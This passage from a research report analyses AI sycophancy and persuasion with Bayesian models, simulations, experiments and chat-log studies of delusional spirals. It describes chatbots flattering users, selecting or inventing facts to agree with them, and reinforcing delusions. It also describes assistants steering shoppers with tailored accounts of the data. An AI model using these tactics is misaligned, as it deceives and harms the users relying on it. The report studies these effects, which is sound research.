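The informed user gives little weight to agreement. She starts out thinking each reply has a 50% chance of being sycophantic, so she expects an inventing bot to agree with her with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if her opinion is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1.14, so one agreeing reply raises her confidence from 50% to 53%, compared with 60% for a naive user. A disagreeing reply lowers it from 50% to 40%, because an inventing bot never disagrees when it is being sycophantic.

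She also learns about the bot from how often it agrees with her. An impartial bot would agree at most 60% of the time on average, so it would have at most a 0.6% chance of agreeing ten times in a row. When she concludes that the bot is very sycophantic, she largely ignores its replies and her belief stays near 50%. This is why false certainty among informed users becomes rarer again once an inventing bot's sycophancy rate reaches 0.6.

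A factual bot's sycophancy is harder to detect than an inventing bot's. Even if the factual bot is sycophantic in every round, it agrees with a true opinion only 84% of the time and with a false one 64% of the time, because in some rounds neither fact supports the user's opinion. Its replies also carry some information, so the user has reason to keep listening. Chandra and colleagues found that a factual bot misled informed users more often than an inventing one did, and they suggest this is because it is harder to detect. Stopping a chatbot from inventing facts would therefore help naive users but might slightly increase the risk to informed ones.

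Random inventions are also hard to detect, because they don't follow the user's opinion. For an informed user, the bot that invents at random was no longer safer than the other inventing bot at sycophancy rates of 0.8 and above.

### When false certainty sustains itself

A naive user who is nearly sure of the falsehood voices it almost every time. Her false belief then sustains itself if more than half of the replies support it. An impartial bot's replies support it 40% of the time. An inventing bot's sycophantic replies always support it, so more than half of all its replies do when the sycophancy rate exceeds 1/6 (about 17%). A factual bot's sycophantic replies support it only 64% of the time, so the sycophancy rate has to exceed 5/12 (about 42%).

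Below these levels, a naive user who reaches 99% has had a run of bad luck, and she would probably recover if she kept talking. Chandra and colleagues still count this as a catastrophe because she might act on the belief before she recovers, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

Chandra and colleagues put the sycophancy rate of real chatbots at roughly 50% to 70%, citing a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues. That is high enough for either kind of bot to trap a naive user. But the benchmark measured how often models changed their answers when users disagreed, and a change can be for the better. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) report that models in the same benchmark switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases, which is below both thresholds. Neither figure directly estimates the sycophancy rate in the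 simulation.

### Checking the results against the 1-in-99 bound

A Bayesian user who starts at 50% and assigns the right probabilities to messages becomes 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one of every 99 conversations, as derived in the previous section. Naive users in the simulation become this sure of falsehoods many times more often than that, because they assign the wrong probabilities.

For informed users, the bound on false certainty holds only on average across sycophancy rates. An informed user's probabilities are right for a bot whose rate is drawn at random from the range she considers possible. She can therefore exceed the bound at one rate if she stays far enough below it at others. If the eleven simulated rates were the only possible ones, and she considered them equally likely, false certainty at a single rate could in principle be as common as 11 in 99.

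The published results are well within the bound. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the axis ends at 1.5% on the graph for informed users and at 60% on the graph for naive users. By comparison, a naive user who talks to an impartial bot for 100 rounds becomes falsely certain about 0.7% of the time by chance alone. Sycophancy therefore measurably affects informed users at some rates, but its average effect can't be large.

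### What "even in ideal Bayesians" establishes

The title of the paper by Chandra and colleagues refers to delusional spiralling "even in ideal Bayesians", but the dramatic results come from the naive user, who is ideal only in how she updates her beliefs. She is certain that the bot is impartial, and no number of agreeing replies can change her mind, because she gives no probability to any alternative. Her case still shows that a wrong belief about how the bot selects its replies is enough to produce false certainty, without laziness, wishful thinking or any error in reasoning from evidence.

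The result for informed users is much weaker. Chandra and colleagues' comparison of it to Bayesian persuasion is loose, because the informed user doesn't know the bot's sycophancy rate. If she did, the 1-in-99 bound would hold at each rate separately. The simulations also don't test Chandra and colleagues' claim that the ideal Bayesian is an upper bound on how robust humans can be.

Being informed also requires more than knowing that the assistant is biased and in which direction. In the shopping example, suppose the assistant chooses among three facts in each round, but the shopper thinks it chooses between two. With a bad product, it then has something favourable to report 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% of the time. That is above the 75% at which her confidence starts to grow, so she drifts towards certainty that the product is good, even though she corrects for the bias and underestimates the choice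 by only one fact.

This may help explain two cases that Chandra and colleagues mention. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both came to suspect their chatbots were sycophantic, yet continued to spiral. They may have corrected too little for the bias, or they may not have been reasoning in a Bayesian way. Two cases can't show how well suspicion works in general, since people whose doubts ended a spiral early are less likely to make the news.

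### Evidence generated from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths study a user who is looking for a pattern and asks a chatbot for examples. In their model, she has several hypotheses and tells the chatbot one of them, drawn at random according to how strongly she believes each. The chatbot then generates an example as if that hypothesis were true. She mistakes it for an independent example from the real world and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

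They prove that she makes no progress on average:

1. Before she hears from the chatbot, she can work out how probable each example is, by averaging over her hypotheses according to how much she believes each.
2. The chatbot's examples occur with exactly these probabilities, because it generates them from a hypothesis drawn from her beliefs.
3. A Bayesian user's average posterior equals her prior if messages occur with the probabilities she expects.
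4. So her average belief in every hypothesis, including the true one, stays where it was. The same holds in the next round, and in every round after that.

The chatbot removes the surprises that real data would give a user whose prior is inaccurate. With real data, she would see things more or less often than she expected, and this would move her towards the truth.

Individual users still change their minds and become more confident as they do. A user of this chatbot behaves exactly like someone learning from honest data in a world whose true pattern was drawn at random from her own initial beliefs. If her hypotheses make different predictions, she eventually becomes certain of one of them, and the chance that she settles on a given hypothesis equals the probability she initially gave it. A user who initially gives the truth a 20% chance therefore has an 80% chance of becoming certain of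 something false.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They recruited 557 people online and asked them to work out a rule that the numbers 2-4-6 follow. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess a narrower one, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. After the first round, the sequences came from a chatbot running GPT-5.1, under one of five sets of instructions. In the random condition, the chatbot took the sequences from a prepared list of random even numbers.

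| Condition | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to be agreeable | 11.8% | not reported |
| Sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Every sequence obeyed the true rule, including those on the random list and those the chatbot was instructed to choose for or against the user's guess. A sequence such as 8-10-12 is true evidence, but it misleads someone who doesn't know why she is seeing it. Suppose the numbers go no higher than 20. There are 1,000 ordered sequences of three even numbers, counting those with repeats, but in only eight is each number two more than the last. If the chatbot were drawing at random from the sequences that obey the rule, 8-10-12 would be 125 times more probable under the narrow rule than under the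 true one. A naive Bayesian user believes the chatbot draws this way, so she would be right to grow more confident in her guess.

The difference between random sequences and the default chatbot is large and statistically clear, but other comparisons are less clear. Sequences that contradicted the guess didn't lead to significantly more discoveries than sequences that fitted it. Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot was equivalent to one instructed to confirm guesses, but for discovery they counted any difference within 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is a generous margin when both discovery rates are below 10%. Dropout was higher in the random condition, where 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences. Participants were never told how the chatbot chose its sequences, so the experiment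 can't show how much that knowledge would have helped.

### Sycophantic advice that still helps

A larger experiment found that a sycophantic chatbot can bring people's decisions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants tasks drawn from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either straight away or after talking to a chatbot.

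The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by several measures. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the gap between these people would grow. The chatbot also improved accuracy in the tasks that had correct answers.

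However, instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised the difference between how often it made supporting and opposing arguments to 59 points, and eliminated most of the reduction in the gap. Even then, the gap was not significantly larger than among people without a chatbot.

These results are compatible with the simulations. Suppose a naive user gives the truth a 50% probability and talks to a factual bot that is sycophantic in every round. Half of the time she voices the truth, and 84% of the replies support it. The other half of the time she voices the falsehood, and 36% of the replies support the truth. The average is 60%, the same as with an impartial bot, so sycophancy does her no harm on average in the first round. It harms her later, as she commits to one side and the bot's replies increasingly favor that side. Conlon and Schwardmann studied single conversations about unfamiliar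 tasks, in which the chatbot could offer people plenty of information they hadn't considered. In the number puzzle, by contrast, participants depended on the chatbot for examples, so biased selection left them with little else to learn from.

### Adding other people and stronger feedback

Konigsberg extends the simulation by having the user talk to a friend afterwards. The friend starts at 50%, and over ten rounds the user gives her data points that reflect the user's current belief. The friend treats them as ordinary honest evidence. After the user has talked to an inventing bot with a sycophancy rate of 0.8, the friend's average belief in the truth is 9.8 percentage points lower than if the bot had been impartial. When the user is informed, the friend's average is still 9.4 points lower, although the user almost never becomes falsely certain.

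Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but not the people around them, and suggests that their moderate opinions are harder for a friend to recognise as biased. But the friend in the model doesn't check for bias, and would take an extreme claim just as seriously. A simpler explanation is that informed and naive users have similar beliefs on average. At a sycophancy rate of 1, half of the naive users become certain of the truth and half become certain of the falsehood, while the informed users all stay near 50%. The friend of an informed user is worse off mainly because the user has learned little from the bot and has little to pass on. The friend's mistake is to treat the user's guesses as fresh evidence. Restricting the bot to true facts reduced the effect of naive users on their friends by about 85%.

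Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, replace the rounds of conversation with an equation for how belief changes continuously. Let H be the logarithm of the user's odds on the falsehood, so that H is 0 when she is at 50%. In the simplest case, where she has no initial bias and the bot brings no outside evidence:

rate of change of H = a × H − 2r × sinh(H)

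The first term is the feedback. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the bot echoes the user and how much she enjoys flattery. The second term pulls her back towards 50%, at a speed that depends on r, the rate at which she would change her mind unprompted. The function sinh(H) is close to H when H is small and grows much faster than H when it is large. Near 50%, the feedback is stronger than the pull if a is greater than 2r, and the user then ends up favouring either the truth or the falsehood. If r is 0.5 and a is 2, she becomes about 90% sure of whichever one she favours.

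The equation reproduces the sudden split into opposite convictions but doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Ghosh and colleagues represent an informed user as one who hardly responds to flattery, so her safety is an assumption of the model. They also propose a practical test in which a user starts several separate conversations about the same question, leans slightly in a different direction each time, and sees whether the chatbot produces conflicting evidence.

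*Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), by the same three researchers, places many such users in a social network with a few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth and ignore everyone else. The teachers can correct a delusion shared across the network. If the teachers start out sufficiently wrong, a few who learn quickly do this sooner than a larger number who learn slowly. The paper also describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up spirals. Chandra and colleagues' informed user would have trouble with such a chatbot because she assumes that the sycophancy rate never changes.

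### Spirals in real conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom they reached through a support group. A language model labelled each message for 28 kinds of behaviour, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Because the researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions and had no comparison group, these figures describe what happens in a spiral but can't show how common spirals are or whether sycophancy causes them.

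These conversations were also far longer than the simulated ones, averaging about 20,000 messages per person. Their length depended partly on their content. For example, conversations tended to go on longer after the user expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. In the simulations, every conversation has the same number of rounds whatever the bot reports.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same logs to study who influences whom. It fitted a statistical model that uses earlier delusional messages, whose influence fades over time, to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. A model in which chatbots and users influence each other fitted the data much better than one in which chatbots only echo their users. Users had a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots' influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer.

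The strongest influence overall was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. By the model's estimate, this roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot's message would endorse a delusion, on average. Chatbots' messages raised the odds that a user's message would do so by about half, as did users' own earlier messages. Chandra and colleagues' sycophantic bot is not influenced by its own earlier messages. It responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced, so it changes its position when she does. A chatbot that sticks to what it said earlier could keep supporting a delusion after the user has begun to doubt it.

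Mehta and colleagues point out that their method can't prove causation. A long conversation on one topic could produce many delusional messages from both sides without either influencing the other. Their labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. So the logs support a feedback loop, but we can't tell from them whether these users were naive Bayesians, who reasoned correctly from a false belief about the chatbot, or people who didn't reason in a Bayesian way.

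## Can a sender persuade by interpreting known facts instead of adding new ones?

A sender can influence a user who already has all the facts by proposing an explanation of them. For example, an estate agent might tell a buyer that houses in an area are expensive because of its schools. The buyer may already know about the prices and the schools, but the agent suggests how they are connected. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call this "model persuasion". A model here is an account of how the data came about. It specifies how probable the data would be if a claim were true and if it were false, so a sender who supplies the model also supplies the likelihood ratio.

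In their theory, the user responds in four steps:

1. She starts with a prior, some data and a default account of her own.
2. The sender, who has seen the same data, proposes another account.
3. She works out how probable the data are under each account, given her prior, and adopts the account that makes them more probable. If there is a tie, she adopts the sender's.
4. She applies Bayes' rule within the account she has adopted and ignores the other one.

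The probability in the third step is the account's fit:

fit = prior × P(data if the claim is true) + (1 − prior) × P(data if the claim is false)

The user can judge accounts but doesn't invent new ones. She also doesn't allow for the fact that the sender can choose an account after seeing the data.

### The trade-off between fit and movement

Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is good, and will buy it if her confidence reaches 50%. She has read five reviews, two unfavourable followed by three favourable. In truth, the reviews are independent, and each is favourable with probability 0.6 if the product is good and 0.4 if it is bad. This exact sequence has probability 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.0346 for a good product and 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.0230 for a bad one. The fit of the true account is 0.3 × 0.0346 + 0.7 × 0.0230, or about 0.026. Under this account her confidence rises to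 39%, and she doesn't buy.

A shopping assistant now tells her that the first two reviews were about an old version that everyone disliked, so only the last three count. This account makes the two bad reviews certain, so its fit depends only on the three good ones. The fit is 0.3 × 0.6³ + 0.7 × 0.4³ = 0.11, about four times that of the true account. She adopts the assistant's account, becomes 59% confident and buys the product, although she has learned no new fact about it.

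An account that changes her belief a lot can't fit very well, however. If an account moves a claim from a prior of q to a posterior of r, Bayes' rule gives:

fit = q × P(data if the claim is true) ÷ r

A probability can't exceed 1, so the fit is at most q/r. If an account lowers her belief, the same reasoning applied to the claim being false gives a limit of (1 − q)/(1 − r).

Intuitively, only surprising data should change someone's mind much, and an account that fits the data well makes them unsurprising. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes a single free throw. Nobody could use that shot to convince us that he is the next LeBron James, because it would be convincing only if made free throws were as rare as players like James.

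For the shopper, five possible accounts compare as follows:

| Account of the five reviews | Fit | Her confidence | Best possible fit at that confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: all five count | 0.026 | 39% | 0.77 |
| The first two were about a bad old version | 0.11 | 59% | 0.51 |
| The same, but good products now get 90% favourable reviews | 0.26 | 83% | 0.36 |
| Good products always get exactly these reviews, and bad ones never do | 0.30 | 100% | 0.30 |
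| Every product was bound to get exactly these reviews | 1 | 30% | 1 |

The limit hardly constrains the assistant, whose account only has to fit better than 0.026. Even an account that makes the shopper certain can fit eleven times better than the truth. The example in the table is absurd, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam allow for users who refuse to consider some accounts. But the ordinary story about an old version is enough to sell the product.

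In their own example, which uses the same pattern of results, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and her next three succeeded. An investor who starts out considering every success rate equally likely, and assumes the rate is constant, gives the next startup a 57% chance. If he hears that "this time is different" and only the last three startups count, he gives it 80%. The data are about five times more probable under this account than under a constant rate, even if the rate really is constant. If he were willing to consider any account at all, a sender could raise his estimate to 99%.

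These results depend on how the user describes her data. Suppose the shopper remembers only that three of the five reviews were favourable. Ten different sequences match that description, so the fit of the true account rises to 0.26, while the fit of the old-version story remains 0.11. She would therefore reject the story. The assistant thus benefits from drawing her attention to the order of the reviews.

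### Why noisy data leave more room

The trade-off protects a user whose own account already explains the data well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe Pat, who thinks there is a 20% chance that an investment fund is good and will invest if he reaches 50%. He believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year. Under his account, this fund's high returns have a fit of 35% and raise his confidence to 43%. If a broker tells him that high returns prove a fund is good, he rejects her account because its fit is only 20%. The highest confidence she can bring him to is 20% ÷ 35% = 57%, slightly more than the 50% he needs to invest. If Pat's prior were 10%, no account that he would accept could persuade him to invest.

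Noise in the reviews weakens this protection. After one favourable review, the true account has a fit of 0.46 for the shopper, so no accepted account can make her more than 0.3 ÷ 0.46 = 65% confident. After a second review, favourable or not, the fit of the true account is below 0.3 and the limit disappears. Each further review roughly halves the fit again, because even under the true account each review is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. If reviews were perfectly reliable, a bad product would get only unfavourable ones, and the true account would have a fit of 0.7 however many she read. No accepted account could then raise her confidence above 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 43%.

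More data can therefore help the sender, whereas an informed Bayesian user who sees more reports usually gets closer to the truth. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that the effect of more data depends on whether the data are open to interpretation. Enough data that the user will read in only one way will rule out any false conclusion. But if she will read the extra data however the sender suggests, then with enough of it the sender can lead her to any conclusion that the unambiguous data haven't ruled out.

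Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply this to *Good to Great*, a management book by Jim Collins. Collins chose 11 companies because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years, then looked for what had made them great. They calculate that 30 years of returns were eight times more probable if the companies had made a leap halfway through than if their average return had been constant. After the book came out, the companies did slightly worse than the market. When nearly 20 more years of returns are included, the data are 25% less probable with the leap than with a constant average. New data can thus undermine an account tailored to old data, but the book was still a top-five business bestseller about 15 years after it appeared.

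The sender's account can also help the user. A patient may have no idea what a test result means until a doctor explains it, and even a slanted explanation may be better than ignoring the result. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that model persuasion harms users on average if their default account is true, but may help them if that account is false.

### Rival senders and honest critics

Adding a second sender does not necessarily correct the first. Suppose a critic wants the shopper not to buy, and she will consider any account. The critic can say that every product was bound to get exactly these reviews. This account has a fit of 1, so no account from the assistant can fit better. It leaves her at her prior of 30%, further from the correct 39% than if she had heard neither sender. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if one sender wants to raise the user's estimate and another wants to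 lower it, she always ends up at her prior.

They draw the same conclusion about a jury that hears opposing lawyers. The jurors reach the verdict they would have reached without the evidence that is open to interpretation. In the corresponding theory of Bayesian persuasion, by contrast, competing lawyers reveal all the evidence. The neutralising result is weaker if jurors will consider only some accounts, and it disappears if every sender wants the same thing.

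A critic who repeats the truth offers little protection, because a sender can easily offer an account that fits the data better. The critic does better with a false account that leads to the right conclusion. For example, he could tell the shopper that good products always get exactly these reviews and bad ones get them two-thirds of the time. This account has a fit of 0.77 and leaves her estimate that the product is good at the correct 39%, and no account that fits at least as well can raise it further. In the startup example, a critic of this kind reduces the highest estimate a sender can produce from 99% to 76%. An honest adviser who admits that some of the data are noise is therefore at a disadvantage.

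Correcting a false account may also be hard because a causal link can be harder to refute than to establish. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) study a sender who tells the user which variables matter and how they cause one another. The sender can often establish a true causal link by disclosing only one or two well-chosen variables, but to convince the user that two things are not causally linked, it has to disclose every common cause. For instance, if people who use a fitness app are healthier than people who don't, a critic who denies that the app helps would have to identify everything that makes people both healthier and more likely to use it.

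### Why private messages are stronger

An account that persuades one user may fail with another. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, Pat's fellow investor Oscar thinks there is a 40% chance that the fund is good. Oscar considers past returns uninformative and thinks that 64% of all funds had high past returns. Each man will invest once he thinks the chance that the fund is good has reached 50%.

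The broker can persuade each of them separately. She can tell Oscar that all good funds and 40% of bad ones had high returns. This account fits the facts as well as his own and makes him 62.5% confident that the fund is good. She can tell Pat that all good funds but only 20% of bad ones had high returns, which makes him 56% confident.

No single message persuades both Pat and Oscar. Pat accepts the account meant for Oscar, but it raises his confidence to only 38%. Oscar rejects the account meant for Pat because it makes high returns too rare for it to compete with his own account. A public message can even backfire. If Pat's prior were 25%, he would invest without persuasion, and the message meant for Oscar would dissuade him.

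A sender therefore gains most from private messages when its users differ in their priors and default accounts. A chatbot, unlike a newspaper advertisement, can give each user a different explanation.

### Accounts offered before the facts arrive

So far, the sender has seen the data before proposing an account. In *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024), the sender speaks first, without knowing what the user will observe, and can offer several accounts at once. The user later adopts whichever account best fits what she observes.

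Aina's main example is a politician who tells voters before an election both that the system is fair and that his opponents may have rigged it. A voter who expects him to win believes the first story if he wins and the second if he loses, because that story better fits the result. Either way, she becomes more confident that he is the rightful winner. Telling both stories in advance also makes the second more credible than if he had thought of it after losing.

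The shopper can fall for the same trick. Suppose her confidence is 30% and she is about to read one review. The assistant offers her two accounts:

- Reviewers are honest: good products always get favourable reviews, and bad ones get them 35% of the time.
- Competitors sabotage good products: good products always get unfavourable reviews, and bad ones get them 35% of the time.

If the review is favourable, the first account has a fit of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.545, compared with 0.455 for the second. She adopts the first account, becomes 55% confident, and buys the product. If the review is unfavourable, the fits are reversed, so she adopts the second account, again becomes 55% confident, and still buys the product.

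The shopper's possible posteriors no longer average to her prior, so they are not Bayes-plausible. The assistant now makes a sale every time, compared with 60% of the time under its best disclosure policy for an informed Bayesian shopper. With the same stakes as before, a $100 gain or loss on each product, she loses an average of $40 per product.

There is still a limit. Suppose the assistant wants her to reach r₁ after a favourable review and r₂ after an unfavourable one, both above her prior of q. The first account must win after a favourable review and the second after an unfavourable one. Each account's probabilities for the two reviews add up to 1, so this is possible only if the two winning fits add up to at least 1. They can be at most q/r₁ and q/r₂, which gives the condition:

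q/r₁ + q/r₂ ≥ 1

With a prior of 30%, the assistant can raise her belief to 60% whichever review she sees, but it can't raise it above 60% in both cases. With a prior of 50%, it can lead her to any belief after each review.

Aina proves more generally that a sender can produce any combination of beliefs if the user's prior for every possibility is at least 1 divided by the number of different messages the user might see. With only two kinds of review, the threshold is 50%, so the shopper's 30% is too low. With ratings of one to five stars, the threshold would be 20%, and the assistant could decide in advance what she would believe after each rating.

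A user could defend herself by insisting on a single account that covers every possible observation. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2022) studies a user who accepts only accounts that do this and that give the right overall frequency for each observation. This limits what the sender can make her believe, but Ispano shows that it can also leave her worse off, because letting the sender offer different accounts for different news sometimes benefits both sides.

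### An experiment with investors and advisors

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory on people recruited online. In each round, an investor and an advisor saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success had probably changed as a result. The investor had to estimate the current chance of success. The advisor sent the investor an account made up of three numbers: the year of the change and the chances of success before and after it.

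The experimenters paid some advisors for producing high estimates, some for low ones and some for accurate ones. Investors knew that the three types were equally common but not which type their advisor was. In one version, with 360 participants, advisors knew the true numbers. In another, with 360 others, advisors knew only what the investors knew, and the investors were aware of this.

| | Advisor knew the truth | Advisor knew no more than the investor |
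|---|---|---|
| Paid for high estimates | +5.1 points | +4.0 points |
| Paid for low estimates | −6.4 points | −5.6 points |

The figures show the difference, on a scale from 0 to 100, between investors' estimates and those of investors whose advisors were paid for accuracy. All four differences are statistically significant. The second column is more informative because those advisors had no information to pass on. Still, an investor who finds the calculation hard might reasonably treat the advisor's analysis as help with it, so being influenced by it isn't proof of a mistake.

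Advisors also shaped their accounts as the theory predicts. Those who wanted high estimates exaggerated the current chance of success and understated the earlier one, which made the contrast fit the data better. Those who wanted low estimates did the reverse.

To test whether fit persuades people, Barron and Fries had the investors choose between a human advisor's account and a computer program's, without knowing which was which. The program always gave the true current chance of success, but its explanation of the past fitted the data as well as possible in some rounds and was random in others. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's account when the program's explanation fitted well than when it was random. Only the explanation had changed, so this is good evidence that fit matters. But the effect is modest, and far from the theory's assumption that people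 always choose the better-fitting account.

In another round, the program gave the whole truth, and investors still chose the human's account 49% of the time. The truth had no advantage, but this doesn't show that the human advisors were skilled deceivers. A third of them were trying to be accurate, and ten years of noisy results are often not enough to tell a true account from a false one.

Barron and Fries tried three ways of protecting investors from advisors who knew the truth: revealing the advisor's incentives, asking investors for their own explanation first, and preventing the advisor from seeing the company's results. None significantly reduced the average error of investors with biased advisors, which was about 15 points. Revealing the incentives did help investors whose advisors were lying, but about 30% of the messages from biased advisors were true, and investors may have become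 too sceptical of those. In February 2025, Barron and Fries (2025) registered a follow-up, *Narrative Persuasion 3*, with 720 participants to test disclosure, warnings and asking for investors' own beliefs first when advisors have no extra information.

An account can attract people by promising a good outcome as well as by fitting the facts. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a rival theory by Eliaz and Spiegler, in which people adopt whichever account promises them the better outcome, however inaccurate it is. An experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, reported in an overview by Barron and Fries (2024), found some support for both this theory and the one based on fit. About 40% of students used the data to rule out explanations, as did a smaller share of the general population. Others commonly chose the explanation that promised the highest payoff.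 A simulated user who judges accounts only by their fit would therefore not reproduce this attraction to hopeful accounts.

### Does such a user deserve the name Bayesian?

She follows Bayes' rule once she has adopted an account, and even her choice of account resembles Bayesian reasoning. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that this choice is equivalent to considering all the accounts she has heard equally likely at first, then picking the most probable one given the data. She departs from Bayes' rule by then treating that account as certain. She also gives no weight to accounts she hasn't heard, and as much initial weight to a far-fetched account as to a sensible one. In this report's terms, she is a boundedly rational user.

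A fully Bayesian user would have a prior over accounts as well as over the product. After seeing the data, she would weight each account by its prior times its fit, then average the accounts' conclusions using these weights.

Suppose she considers only two accounts of the five reviews, the true one and the story about an old version. If she initially thinks them equally likely, the story gets 81% of the weight after she sees the reviews. Her confidence is then 55%, so she still buys. If she starts by giving the story only a 10% chance, it ends up with 31% of the weight, her confidence is 45%, and she doesn't buy. Averaging over accounts therefore protects her only if she also has sensible priors about them.

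Such priors work particularly well against accounts that a sender has tailored to the data. Five reviews can form 32 possible sequences, and for each one the assistant could have said that good products always get exactly that sequence. If she gives the 32 accounts together a 10% chance and the truth 90%, the account that matches her data has a prior probability of only 0.3%. Because it fits the data better than the truth does, its probability rises to about 4%, and her confidence is 41%, barely above the correct 39%.

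The trick of offering two accounts in advance doesn't work on her either. If she considers honest reviewers and sabotage equally likely, a favourable review has a 50% chance of appearing whether the product is good or bad, so seeing one leaves her belief at 30%.

However, averaging can make a user easier to persuade. If her default account explains the data perfectly, a user who picks the best fit will reject any account that fits less well, while one who averages will give it some weight. Aina shows that any combination of beliefs a Bayesian with a prior over accounts could hold, across all the observations she might make, is also possible for a user who picks the best fit.

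Real people can't assign priors to explanations they have never thought of. When a user hears a new explanation, she has to judge how plausible she would have found it before she saw the data, and a sender can exploit her if she overestimates this. If she had already considered every possible explanation, a sender who knew no more than she did could not change her beliefs by offering one.

Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, measured how much weight people give to competing accounts. The most common rule was to give all the weight to the account that fitted the data best. Some participants spread their weight over several accounts, as a Bayesian would, but often with systematic biases. These biases frequently made participants more certain of a conclusion whatever the data turned out to be, which can't happen to a Bayesian.

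## Can curation algorithms polarise users who are all Bayesian?

A curation algorithm selects and ranks what each user of a platform sees. It can lead Bayesian users to opposite conclusions, but this is rare if they share a prior and know how the algorithm selects content. Critics blame these algorithms for narrow consumption, or "filter bubbles", in which a user sees an ever smaller range of content, and for divergent belief, in which users grow confident of opposite conclusions. Either problem can occur without the other. Someone who watches only chess videos may have no false beliefs, and two people who read the same newspaper can draw opposite conclusions from it.

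### How users narrow their own consumption

Users can end up in a filter bubble without any algorithm. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulate users who each try 20 of 200 items, such as films. A user doesn't know how much she will enjoy an item until she tries it. But the items lie on a circle, and she tends to enjoy nearby items about equally, so trying one helps her predict how much she will enjoy its neighbours.

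Suppose the circle has only four items, and she initially expects a value of 0 from each. She tries one, and it is worth 0.5 to her. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5, she now expects 0.25 from the items on either side and 0.125 from the one opposite, so she tries a neighbour next. If the first item is worth −0.5 instead, she expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the item opposite. A user who cares only about expected value then tries the opposite item. But she is also less uncertain about the neighbours than about the opposite item, so a sufficiently cautious user stays close even after a bad experience. Over time, users choose items that are closer and closer together.

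Recommendations reduce this narrowing. In the simulations, an item's value to a user has one part that all users share and another that is specific to her. The recommender is given the shared part and combines it with her beliefs to suggest an item. This leads her to good items in parts of the circle that she hasn't explored, so she consumes a wider range than she would alone. However, every user's recommendations draw on the same shared information, so different users' choices overlap more than they would without recommendations, and even more than if each user knew exactly how much she would enjoy every item.

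Aridor and colleagues designed the model to explain the findings of a 2014 study of film watching by Nguyen and colleagues. The study found that even people who didn't follow recommendations watched increasingly similar films, and that recommendations could increase the variety of films people watched. The model shows that Bayesian learning could produce this pattern, but because they designed it to do so, the match isn't independent evidence that Bayesian learning is the actual cause.

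The recommender in this model doesn't manipulate anyone. It has no goal of its own, passes on accurate information and leaves users better off on average. Users still narrow their choices, but they would narrow them more without the recommender, so a tester would be wrong to blame it. Among users who get no recommendations and don't mind risk, those with the least varied choices even tend to be the best off, because they have found something they like and stayed near it. But the simulations keep users' tastes fixed, so they can't show whether a recommender would change those tastes to make users easier to please.

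### Choosing whom to follow

Users of a social network partly decide what the algorithm can choose from, because they choose whom to follow. *The Impact of Curation Algorithms on Social Network Content Quality and Structure* (Berman and Katona, 2016) models this choice, along with producers' choice of how good to make their content. Everyone in the model values quality, but users differ in the kind of content they like.

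If the network is fixed, curation makes the content that users consume more polarised. But a later version of the paper, *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks*, shows that curation also changes the network. Users become less selective and follow more people, which can broaden the range of content they see. Producers face a prisoner's dilemma in which each has reason to outdo the others, but all would be better off if none did.

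Whether a bubble forms then depends on what the algorithm selects for. An algorithm that filters content perfectly creates a bubble if producers can improve quality cheaply. One that selects for quality leads users to follow more people, lowers polarisation and doesn't create a bubble.

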